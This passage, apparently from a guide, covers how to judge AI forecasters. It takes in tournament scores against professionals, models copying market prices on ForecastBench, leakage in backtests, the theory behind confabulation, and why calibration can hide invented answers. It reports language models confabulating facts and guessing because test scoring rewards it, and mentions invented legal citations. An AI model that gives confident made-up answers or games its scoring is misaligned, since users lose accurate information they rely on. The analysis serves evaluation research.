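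Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. If it used the questions that both groups answered, it would tend to pick bots that had been lucky on them, and the bot team would look better than it was.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's *head-to-head score* is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave to what happened to the probability the professionals gave. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If an event happens after the bots said 57% and the professionals said 60%, the bots score about −5.

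| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

In mid-2025, the bots assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcomes than the professionals did, on a geometric average. By summer 2026, the difference was about a quarter of 1%. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead, which implies the rough interval in the last row, so the data are compatible with a lead of several points for either side. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784).

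Almost all of the bots' improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. Their scores in the first four seasons showed no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that their true level could have been about −15 throughout. Extrapolating from those scores would therefore not have predicted the later improvement.

When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The best individual bot scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

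The buyer would probably be using something simpler than any of the top bots. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which combined a standard OpenAI model with a news search and the short instructions described above, came 18th of 173 in spring. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. That delay is small, but she still can't assume the chatbot on her phone would forecast as well as the best ten bots.

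### Skill beyond the market price

ForecastBench gives the systems in its main tournament the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can score well on market questions by repeating that price.

Some models came close to simply copying the market prices they were shown. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. They concluded that copying works because markets are accurate, but shows little about the model's own ability. Copying had a further advantage on ForecastBench, according to its conference slides (2025), because the benchmark scored forecasts against the crowd's current estimate until a market question was settled.

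Copying can also be a deliberate part of a system. When Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

A buyer who can already see a market price needs to know what a system adds to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 13 would seem significantly better by luck even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market.

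Dominus is a pseudonym, but the institute confirms in its own posts the mix of questions, the ten-day-old price and the use of the market's Brier score to measure difficulty. The count of 442 is Dominus's own calculation.

Dominus also words the result incorrectly, saying that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown. The adjusted scores subtract the market's Brier score on the day forecasts were due, when the price reflected ten more days of news. Over 3,175 questions, the later price scored 0.0767, better than the earlier price's 0.0843. A system that copied the earlier price exactly would therefore do worse than the market in this test.

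Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 (75%) did no better than a system that simply copied the price it was given. That count doesn't allow for luck. For systems that couldn't look up newer prices, this comparison is fairer than one against those prices, but that matters less for systems with web access.

Two entries came close to beating the later price. Before correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters' median. Dominus argues that neither p-value needs correcting because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute had singled out for doing well on much of the same data.

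The institute also runs its own basic models twice on the same market questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus found a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so the typical model made slightly worse forecasts than the price it was given. Even if there is no market in export bans, 51.5 is probably too pessimistic a figure for the buyer to apply to a system that can search, since the institute's basic models generally had no access to news.

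*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It fits a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds a model's forecast and measures how much the logarithmic score improves. Even a forecaster less accurate than the market can improve the score if its forecasts contain information missing from the price. Over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the average improvement was about 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. For superforecasters in the 2024 round, the improvement was about 0.09, roughly three-fifths of the gap between forecasters A and B on the 100 questions about crop exports.

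The human figure comes from 23 people in a single round, and the model figure comes from standard models, not specialised systems like Cassi's. Outside systems that did their own research scored somewhat higher, although the paper presents this as suggestive, not as a finding. The paper was written by people who also develop forecasting systems, so they have an interest in how the field measures such systems.

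ForecastBench subtracts the market's score from every entry's score. If all the entries answered the same questions, this shifts their scores by the same amount, so it can't expose copying by changing their order. It can only show where the market's own score, now zero, falls among them, and Dominus recommends that the institute mark that point on its leaderboard.

Comparing the index across dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their lead over the market had not changed. The settled market questions had become harder on average, which lowered the whole scale.

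### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in whether clients believe AI can match them. Its *Not So Fast* objects to the parity finding mainly because the institute compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas Good Judgment's teams discuss questions and revise their answers. An earlier Good Judgment post adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that about eight people answered each one. A basic client order gets at least 16 forecasters.

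These are fair criticisms of the human baseline. Mellers and colleagues found that teamwork was associated with better accuracy, so a test of superforecasters at their best would let them work together. Good Judgment also points out that AI developers now know the templates for dataset questions and can prepare for them. Even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mainly require looking up data.

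Its other evidence is weaker. It describes a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. After the cut, a forecast of 100% scored only 0.0064 better than one of 92%. Someone who rounds every likely event up to 100% would have scored just as well that month.

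FutureEval largely avoids the problem of an old baseline because its professionals make new forecasts each season and can talk to one another. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that the professionals had always led by a large margin. That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer 2026 results, which came out later, don't support it.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people on about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in one 2026 Cup, behind two humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places partway through the summer Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, but wrote a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best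 human forecasters.

Luck can strongly affect results on only fifty questions, so third place in one Cup is weak evidence by itself. Together with FutureEval, though, these results make it hard to argue that top human forecasters are still clearly ahead on questions of this kind. They don't show whether the systems add much information beyond market prices, because bots can find those prices by searching the web. Alexander thinks it is still unclear how well the systems' success carries over to other kinds of forecasts, including conditional forecasts and forecasts about AI itself.

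### Leakage and past crises

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as asking about future events, collecting the forecasts and scoring them as the outcomes arrive. This can take years, so many researchers instead use a *backtest*, in which they ask a model about past events whose outcomes are supposedly unavailable to it. The danger is *leakage*, where the forecaster receives information about the outcome that the test was meant to exclude.

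Suppose that in December a researcher tests a model on whether a country banned rice exports before 1 October. The developer says the model's training text ends in June. That date may be only an estimate, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. If the model can search, the researcher may restrict it to pages dated before July, but a newspaper might have updated a June article after the ban without changing its date.

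The choice of questions can also give away the answer. If a test includes only settled questions and one asks whether a ban will come before 2030, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2030. A model could get a perfect score on such questions by always answering yes, without knowing anything about the subject.

Researchers are trying to make backtests more reliable. *Hindcast* (2026) replays prediction markets to test language models, and *ForecastGym* (2026) offers a controlled, repeatable test. A fixed archive of old news can give every system the same evidence and keep later pages out of search results, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

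This makes it impossible to test a current model cleanly on a crisis covered in its training data. The buyer might want to know whether the model would have predicted the banking crisis of 2008, but it was trained on many accounts of that crisis, and telling it to answer as if it were still August 2008 doesn't erase what it learned from them. Changing the banks' names might hide which crisis it was, but the model would still have learned from later histories which warning signs turned out to matter.

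Human experts also have hindsight, but some made forecasts before the 2008 crisis, and people can still score those. Today's language models have no such record. A developer could train a new model only on text from before 2008, but its results would not be a track record for the buyer's model. The only evidence about the buyer's model that is free of hindsight comes from events after its training ended, a period that may be shorter than a year.

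### Why each new version starts a new record

Forecasting systems change often, and changing even one setting can affect their scores. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 twice with the same instructions and news source. Against Metaculus's other in-house bots, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points a question when set to reason at length and 4.6 on the standard setting. The longer reasoning setting scored higher in all eight such pairs that Metaculus tested.

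A newer model doesn't always score higher. GPT-5.2, also set to reason at length, averaged 8.6, which is lower than GPT-5.1's score, although the difference could easily have been luck. If the buyer's provider replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, she would have some reason to expect similar accuracy, but the old score would not measure the new model's accuracy.

Tournament records can hide changes to an AI forecaster. Metaculus keeps its own bots the same throughout a season, but it lets outside developers change their models and instructions while the tournament is running. A bot's score for the season may therefore combine results from several systems. ForecastBench adds new models to its main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier rankings are too unstable.

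ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, so a new model can soon collect enough results for a fairly precise average. But the questions with the nearest dates settle first. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that ForecastBench's settled questions were skewed towards short-term and dataset questions. Dominus found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain.

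A good score on such questions is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting an export ban several months away, which one of the buyer's advisers gives a 40% chance and the other 70%. The problem is worse for questions about 2036. ForecastBench includes some ten-year questions, but by the time they are settled, developers will probably have replaced every model that answered them.

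## Whether calibration exposes a confident confabulator

The rice buyer still doesn't know whether the model based its 40% on anything. A good record on other questions is some reason to think it did, but an adviser can earn a good record while making up its answers on a minority of topics. A calibration test on the whole record can miss those answers.

### How confabulation differs from other failures

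Suppose the buyer asks the model at what domestic price the ministry has banned exports in the past. If hundreds of web pages copied a misprint from one news report, the model may give the same wrong price every time. That is an honest error, because the answer is based on what the model learned. If the model learned the right price but gives another because its training rewarded pleasing answers, it is lying. It is confabulating only if it gives a price when nothing it learned bears on the question.

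Overconfidence means assigning an answer a higher probability than the evidence supports, even if the answer itself is reasonable. For example, a model with fair evidence for a price might assign it 95% confidence when 70% would be right. A confabulator needn't be overconfident on average, since underconfidence on topics where it has good evidence can offset overconfidence elsewhere.

### Why language models confabulate

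Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word, leads it to produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of such facts, and 200 of the facts appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing takes the share of items that appear once in a sample as the chance that the next item will be new, so about 20% of further statements from the same source would give facts that aren't in the training text.

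A model that imitates the source well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. For every correct birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong ones. So about 20% of the facts the model generates will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

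false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. The proof assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

The theorem uses "calibration" in an unusual sense, comparing how often the model produces a statement with how often such statements occur in ordinary text. It therefore doesn't imply that an adviser who gives honest percentages must confabulate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a program could avoid making anything up by looking up answers in a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would invent references to well-known articles, which appear many times in its training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that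 limited model capacity may explain these errors.

The 2025 paper extends the argument to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. It uses a model to classify statements, accepting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating statements is then at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying them. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model classifies them badly and so must also make many errors when generating them. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

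An export decree that one local newspaper reported once is much like a birthday that appears in a single obituary. The buyer is therefore most likely to get invented facts on obscure subjects, where she will also find them hardest to check.

After the first stage, developers train the model further, partly to stop it from making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI models work against this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

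"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure, then giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and minus three for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. For any threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t) points.

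In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. When the instructions set a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The same study had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers conflicted, without stating any scoring rule. Going by the scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of the total, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the more careful version lower.

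This is good evidence about what leaderboards reward, but it doesn't show how much of current models' guessing they caused. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Three signals of confidence

As a model writes, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The *token probability* of an answer is usually the geometric average of the probabilities of its tokens. For a multiple-choice question, it may be the probability of the chosen letter, such as B. In longer answers, it also reflects the choice of wording. A model can answer every time that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

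A user can also ask the model how sure it is. This *stated confidence* is easy to get, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is only more generated text. According to the paper, a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

The remaining signal is agreement across repeated answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* measures it by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the *semantic entropy* is the sum of −p ln p over the groups. Ten answers that name the same price have an entropy of 0. If seven name one price, two another and one a third, the entropy is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests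 the model is confabulating.

The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

### How well the signals work

A useful confidence signal should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a useless one.

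Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared the signals in nine open models on mathematics and general knowledge. These are their averages over 36 combinations of model and task:

| Signal | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0.222 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 | 0.281 |
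| Agreement across 100 answers | 0.090 | 0.836 | 0.125 |

Agreement was clearly best on all three measures. Generating a hundred answers per question takes a lot of computation, but *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* used only ten and reported an average AUROC of 0.790. An entropy measure based on wording rather than meaning averaged 0.691.

It is less certain which of the other two signals, token probability or stated confidence, better separates correct answers from wrong ones. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured each answer's token probability twice, changing only the text before it. The AUROC was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on the same answers, so it beat token probability only in the bare-question setup. When Kim and Kang supplied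 answers for the models to rate, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

Stated confidence often stays near the top of the scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that five small Qwen models claimed at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. The models could also choose to answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

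Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence in words, such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", and converted the words to recalibrated probabilities. On 842 questions, these probabilities had a calibration error of 0.033, lower than the 0.068 for agreement. But agreement had twice the discrimination (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing a signal by calibration error alone would have meant picking the less useful one.

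Recalibration doesn't expose a confident confabulator. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it cut the calibration error of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. But the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

Training a model to be calibrated can have the same result. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, a measure of discrimination, did not rise, because the model kept using a few high percentages and only changed how often it used each. Between an easier mathematics test and a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average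 confidence dropped by only 9.7%. An extra training stage that taught the model to use the whole scale improved both calibration and discrimination.

The best-known models aren't always overconfident. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol underconfident about biological hypotheses. The models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always said 50%.

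### The adviser who always says 90%

Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions about whether a country will ban exports of some crop. It says yes or no each time and always claims to be 90% sure. Eighty questions concern large exporters that the international press covers closely, and it gets 78 of them right. The other 20 concern small exporters about which it knows nothing. It makes up a story about each and gets 12 right.

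In total it is right 90 times out of 100, exactly as often as it claims.

| Questions | Right | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 on large exporters | 78 | 90% | 97.5% | 0.03 |
| 20 on small exporters | 12 | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| All 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The Brier scores follow from a formula in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026). If an adviser always states confidence *q* and is right with frequency *a*, the adviser's Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*), which is 0.81 − 0.8*a* when *q* is 90%.

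The overall calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer, right or wrong, carries the same 90% confidence. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this combination. An AUROC would show the buyer that the stated confidence doesn't help her tell a good answer from a bad one. But it wouldn't show her where the bad answers are, and an honest adviser who was right 90% of the time on every topic would also score 0.5.

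The overall Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either. The adviser's 0.09 looks excellent compared with the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but it comes from forecasts for the large exporters, which make up most of the record.

Scoring by topic exposes the confabulator. On small exporters, the adviser overstates its accuracy by 30 percentage points, and its Brier score of 0.33 is worse than always answering 50% would score. These questions make up a fifth of the total but account for eight of its ten errors. If the buyer replaced the adviser's stated 90% confidence with 97.5% on large exporters and 60% on small ones, the overall Brier score would improve to 0.0675.

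This can save her a lot of money. Suppose all 100 answers were "no ban", an unexpected ban costs her $50,000, and a contract that protects her fully costs $10,000. She should buy a contract when the chance of a ban is above 20%. If she believes the 90%, she never buys one, and the ten bans cost her $500,000. If she knows about the two topics, she spends $200,000 on contracts for the 20 small exporters and loses $100,000 on two bans by large ones, for a total of $300,000.

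Twenty settled questions on small exporters would usually be enough for her to find a weakness this large, if their outcomes were independent. An adviser who is really right 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of getting 15 or fewer right out of 20, while one who is right 60% of the time has a 95% chance.

Calibration results can depend on which group a test covers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. In English, stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated, so a developer who tested only in English would have had no reason to prefer either signal. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability.

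### When nobody knows which topics are weak

The buyer found the problem because she happened to separate large exporters from small ones. If she had grouped the questions by continent instead, and each continent had four large exporters for every small one, the expected accuracy would have been about 90% on every continent. A continent where small exporters made up 40% of the questions would have an expected accuracy of 82.5%. She would need about 150 questions from that continent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

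She could try many groupings, but then luck would produce false alarms. Suppose an honest adviser is right 90% of the time on each of 20 topics, and she scores 20 questions on each, which requires 400 settled questions. There is a 59% chance that at least one topic will show 15 or fewer right answers. If she lowers the cutoff from 15 to 13, the chance of any false alarm falls below 5%, but she has only a 75% chance of catching a topic on which the adviser is right 60% of the time.

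She has to choose the groups before she sees the outcomes. Otherwise she could put every wrong answer in one group and make any adviser look like a confabulator. Computer scientists call calibration within many overlapping groups at once *multicalibration*. It is a much stricter test than calibration on the whole record, but it covers only the groups someone thought to include.

Good calibration in a new field isn't evidence of knowledge there. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. The model's calibration carried over, but its ability to rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones did not.

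Checking whether the adviser repeats its answers can help, because the buyer can do it without knowing the weak topics or waiting for outcomes. She could ask each of the 100 questions ten times in separate conversations, then score the questions with consistent answers separately from the rest. If the adviser's stories about small exporters lead it to answer "ban" in some conversations and "no ban" in others, most of those questions will fall into the inconsistent group. She couldn't do this with the consultant, who would remember the previous answer.

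The method fails when a model is consistently wrong, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge. Yes-or-no questions make this more likely. A model with no information about a country may answer "no ban" all ten times because bans are rare, and a model with good information about the ministry may do the same. Likewise, ten probability forecasts of 40% could reflect either careful judgment or a tendency to default to 40%.

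Asking a model about details gives more chances to catch it inventing things. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The researchers split the biographies into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether GPT-4 answered them consistently. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The buyer could similarly ask the model several times for the date and terms of the country's last export ban. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that the forecast was sound, but inconsistent ones would be good grounds for distrusting the reasons the model gave for it.

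### Relying on a confident answer

Professional training doesn't always protect people from believing made-up answers that sound fluent. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine after submitting legal research that cited cases they believed were real but a language model had made up. We can't tell from one incident how often people trust confident answers too much, but these lawyers could have looked the cases up, which the rice buyer can't do with October's decision.

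If stated confidence were a good guide to accuracy, she could save effort by checking only the answers with low percentages. Zollo and colleagues tested a version of this by discarding the answers with the lowest confidence and measuring the accuracy of the rest. When they used stated confidence to choose which answers to discard, accuracy improved more slowly than when they used a score they had trained to predict agreement, and then it levelled off. She couldn't use the percentages to decide which answers to check first if they came from the adviser who always says 90%.

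### Whether the 90% is good enough

A defender of that adviser could say that the buyer asked how often it was right and got a true answer. If she can't tell which questions it confabulates on, 90% is the correct probability for her to use when betting on its answers. She would judge a human consultant the same way, and no consultant is equally good on every topic. Someone looking back over any record can find a group of questions on which the adviser did badly.

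That last point applies to groups chosen after the outcomes are known, but the small exporters weren't chosen that way. Fewer people write about them, so Kalai and Vempala's argument gives her a reason to expect trouble there before any result comes in. She also asks an adviser mainly when she can't find the answer herself, so her questions are more likely than most to fall in the weak fifth.

The defender is therefore right only while the buyer has no information about which kind of question she is asking. Once she knows it concerns a small exporter, she should use the 60%. Ignoring it would have cost her $200,000 in the example.

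The same test works on a human consultant who invents stories about small exporters, as long as enough questions settle. A consultant who gets one such question a year would need 20 years to answer 20. A model could answer 20 old questions in a minute, but it may have seen the answers in training, so it too has to be tested on new ones. Until those settle, the buyer can ask the model the same question repeatedly and look for contradictions, but she still can't tell a well-founded "no ban" from a habitual one.

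## How regime change alters a forecaster's score

Even if the rice buyer has collected enough settled questions to know how accurate each adviser is on each topic, her figures describe only the conditions under which she collected them. She may start asking about different countries, or export restrictions may become more common everywhere. The signs that used to come before a restriction may no longer help predict one. The adviser may also change. Any of these changes can worsen an adviser's score, sometimes without any loss of skill, and the right correction depends on which one occurred.

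### A different mix of questions

The adviser who always says 90% was right 97.5% of the time about large exporters and 60% of the time about small ones, which made up 20% of its questions. If the buyer's firm starts dealing with smaller countries and their share rises to 60%, the adviser's overall accuracy falls from 90% to

0.4 × 97.5% + 0.6 × 60% = 75%.

The adviser's Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.21, and the adviser now overstates its accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though neither it nor any exporting country has changed. If the buyer had kept separate figures for the two topics, she could still use them, and her own Brier score would be 0.154.

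A new mix of cases can also worsen the score of a forecaster who stays perfectly calibrated. On the 100 questions about crop exports, forecaster B said 10% in 60 cases and 60% in the other 40, and both figures matched the frequencies. Suppose B says 60% whenever the domestic price of the crop has jumped. Prices then jump in more countries, so B says 60% in 80 cases out of 100. If the two frequencies stay the same, half of the cases end in a restriction instead of 30%. B's Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.21 only because B says 60% more often, and a calibrated forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.09 for a calibrated forecast of 10%. The score of forecaster A, who says 30% every time, rises from 0.21 to 0.29.

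### A higher base rate

Suppose instead that B says 60% after rumours in the trade press, most of which come from officials already preparing a restriction. In the old regime, rumours came before 24 of the 30 restrictions (80%) and circulated in 16 of the 70 other cases (about 23%). Now restrictions rise from 30% to 50% of cases, but rumours still come before 80% of restrictions and circulate in about 23% of other cases. Researchers call this *label shift*, meaning that the outcomes change in frequency but each outcome still produces the same evidence.

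Out of 1,000 new cases, 500 end in a restriction, and rumours come before 400 of these. Rumours also circulate in about 114 of the other 500. A restriction therefore follows 78% of B's 60% forecasts (400 of 514) and 21% of B's 10% forecasts (100 of 486). B's Brier score rises to 0.19 and A's to 0.29.

B's forecasts are now too low in both groups, but B sorts the cases as well as before. The discrimination term rises from 0.06 to 0.082 because outcomes vary more when half of them are restrictions. The odds of a restriction were 3 to 7 and are now even, so the buyer can correct these low forecasts by multiplying the odds in each one by 7/3. That turns 10% into 21% and 60% into 78%, and B's score improves to 0.168.

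She can even work out the new base rate before she sees any outcomes. B now says 60% in 51% of cases, up from 40%, and if rumours keep their meaning, only a base rate of 50% would produce that share. But the calculation fails if B relies on price jumps and only the mix of questions has changed. B would then say 60% in 80% of cases, and the calculation would give a base rate of 100% when the true one is 50%.

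In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how much label shift harms the calibration of language models. Their example is a bank that uses a model to sort customers' messages and passes a message to a person whenever the model is less than 90% sure. The bank chose that threshold when 10% of messages were complaints, but after an outage 40% are. To imitate such changes, they resampled five public datasets, changing how common each category was but not the texts within it. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, with a classifier trained on each task.

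Across 50 moderate shifts, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the classifier's on only one dataset, about financial sentiment, by 1.7 percentage points. Jev's bigger problem was its calibration error before any shift, which was already 0.095 on that dataset and 0.279 on a dataset of hate speech. A correction based only on the model's own predictions, broadly similar to the calculation from B's forecasts, reduced the error under shift by 2.7 and 1.8 points. Recalibration on examples with known answers reduced it far more. A buyer worried about a moderate change in the base rate should therefore first check whether the model was calibrated before the change. The tests did not cover the harder case, in which the messages themselves change.

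### Evidence that loses its meaning

Suppose B goes by price jumps again, and new ministers start restricting exports for diplomatic reasons instead. Restrictions are as common as before, at 30%, but they are now equally likely with or without a price jump. B keeps saying 10% in 60 cases and 60% in 40, and scores

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.27.

A still scores 0.21, so the ranking reverses. B's discrimination has fallen from 0.06 to zero, and a calibration error of 0.06 has appeared, because B still assigns different probabilities to groups of questions that now have the same frequency of outcomes. Forecaster C, who sorted the questions like B but said 0% and 90%, has a larger rise in score, from 0.192 to 0.408, which is a worse result.

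Recalibration can't restore B's lost ability to separate likely restrictions from unlikely ones. At best, it changes both of B's figures to 30%, which makes B's forecasts the same as A's. If the price signal only weakens, B can still be worth following. Their scores tie when restrictions follow 20% of B's 10% forecasts and 45% of B's 60% forecasts, a gap half as large as before.

### A changed adviser

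If a provider updates B so that it sorts questions as before but gives more confident forecasts, its forecasts may become like C's. Its score would then rise from 0.15 to 0.192 even though nothing has changed in any ministry.

Changing a model's settings can be enough to alter its score. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings in eight small language models. One was temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities a model gives to its options. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns a split of 60% to 40% into one of 69% to 31%. The other was quantization, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory.

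A method tested in one study gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It uses old questions to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The models were run on a multiple-choice test at the lowest temperature and coarsest quantization in the study. When the method had been tuned under those same settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Tuning it under other settings lowered this to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case, even though the trained models and the kind of questions were the same.

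Some other combinations did little harm, and some made the sets larger than necessary, so a client can't tell from the size of a change how much damage it will do. The study measured sets of answers, so its figures can't be converted directly into Brier scores. But they show how a provider could make a model's track record unreliable just by moving the model to cheaper hardware.

| Situation | Restrictions in B's low group | Restrictions in B's high group | B's Brier score | A's Brier score |
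|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old regime | 10% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| More questions in the high group | 10% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Higher base rate (label shift) | 21% | 78% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Price signal worthless | 30% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| B updated to say 0% and 90% | 10% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.21 |

The buyer can't tell what changed from the Brier score alone, since a higher base rate and an exaggerating update both put B at about 0.19. She can learn more from the frequencies in the two groups. Both rise when the base rate rises, and they become equal when the evidence no longer predicts the outcome. If they stay the same while the score gets worse, she should look at the mix of questions and at the adviser.

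### What a lifetime average hides

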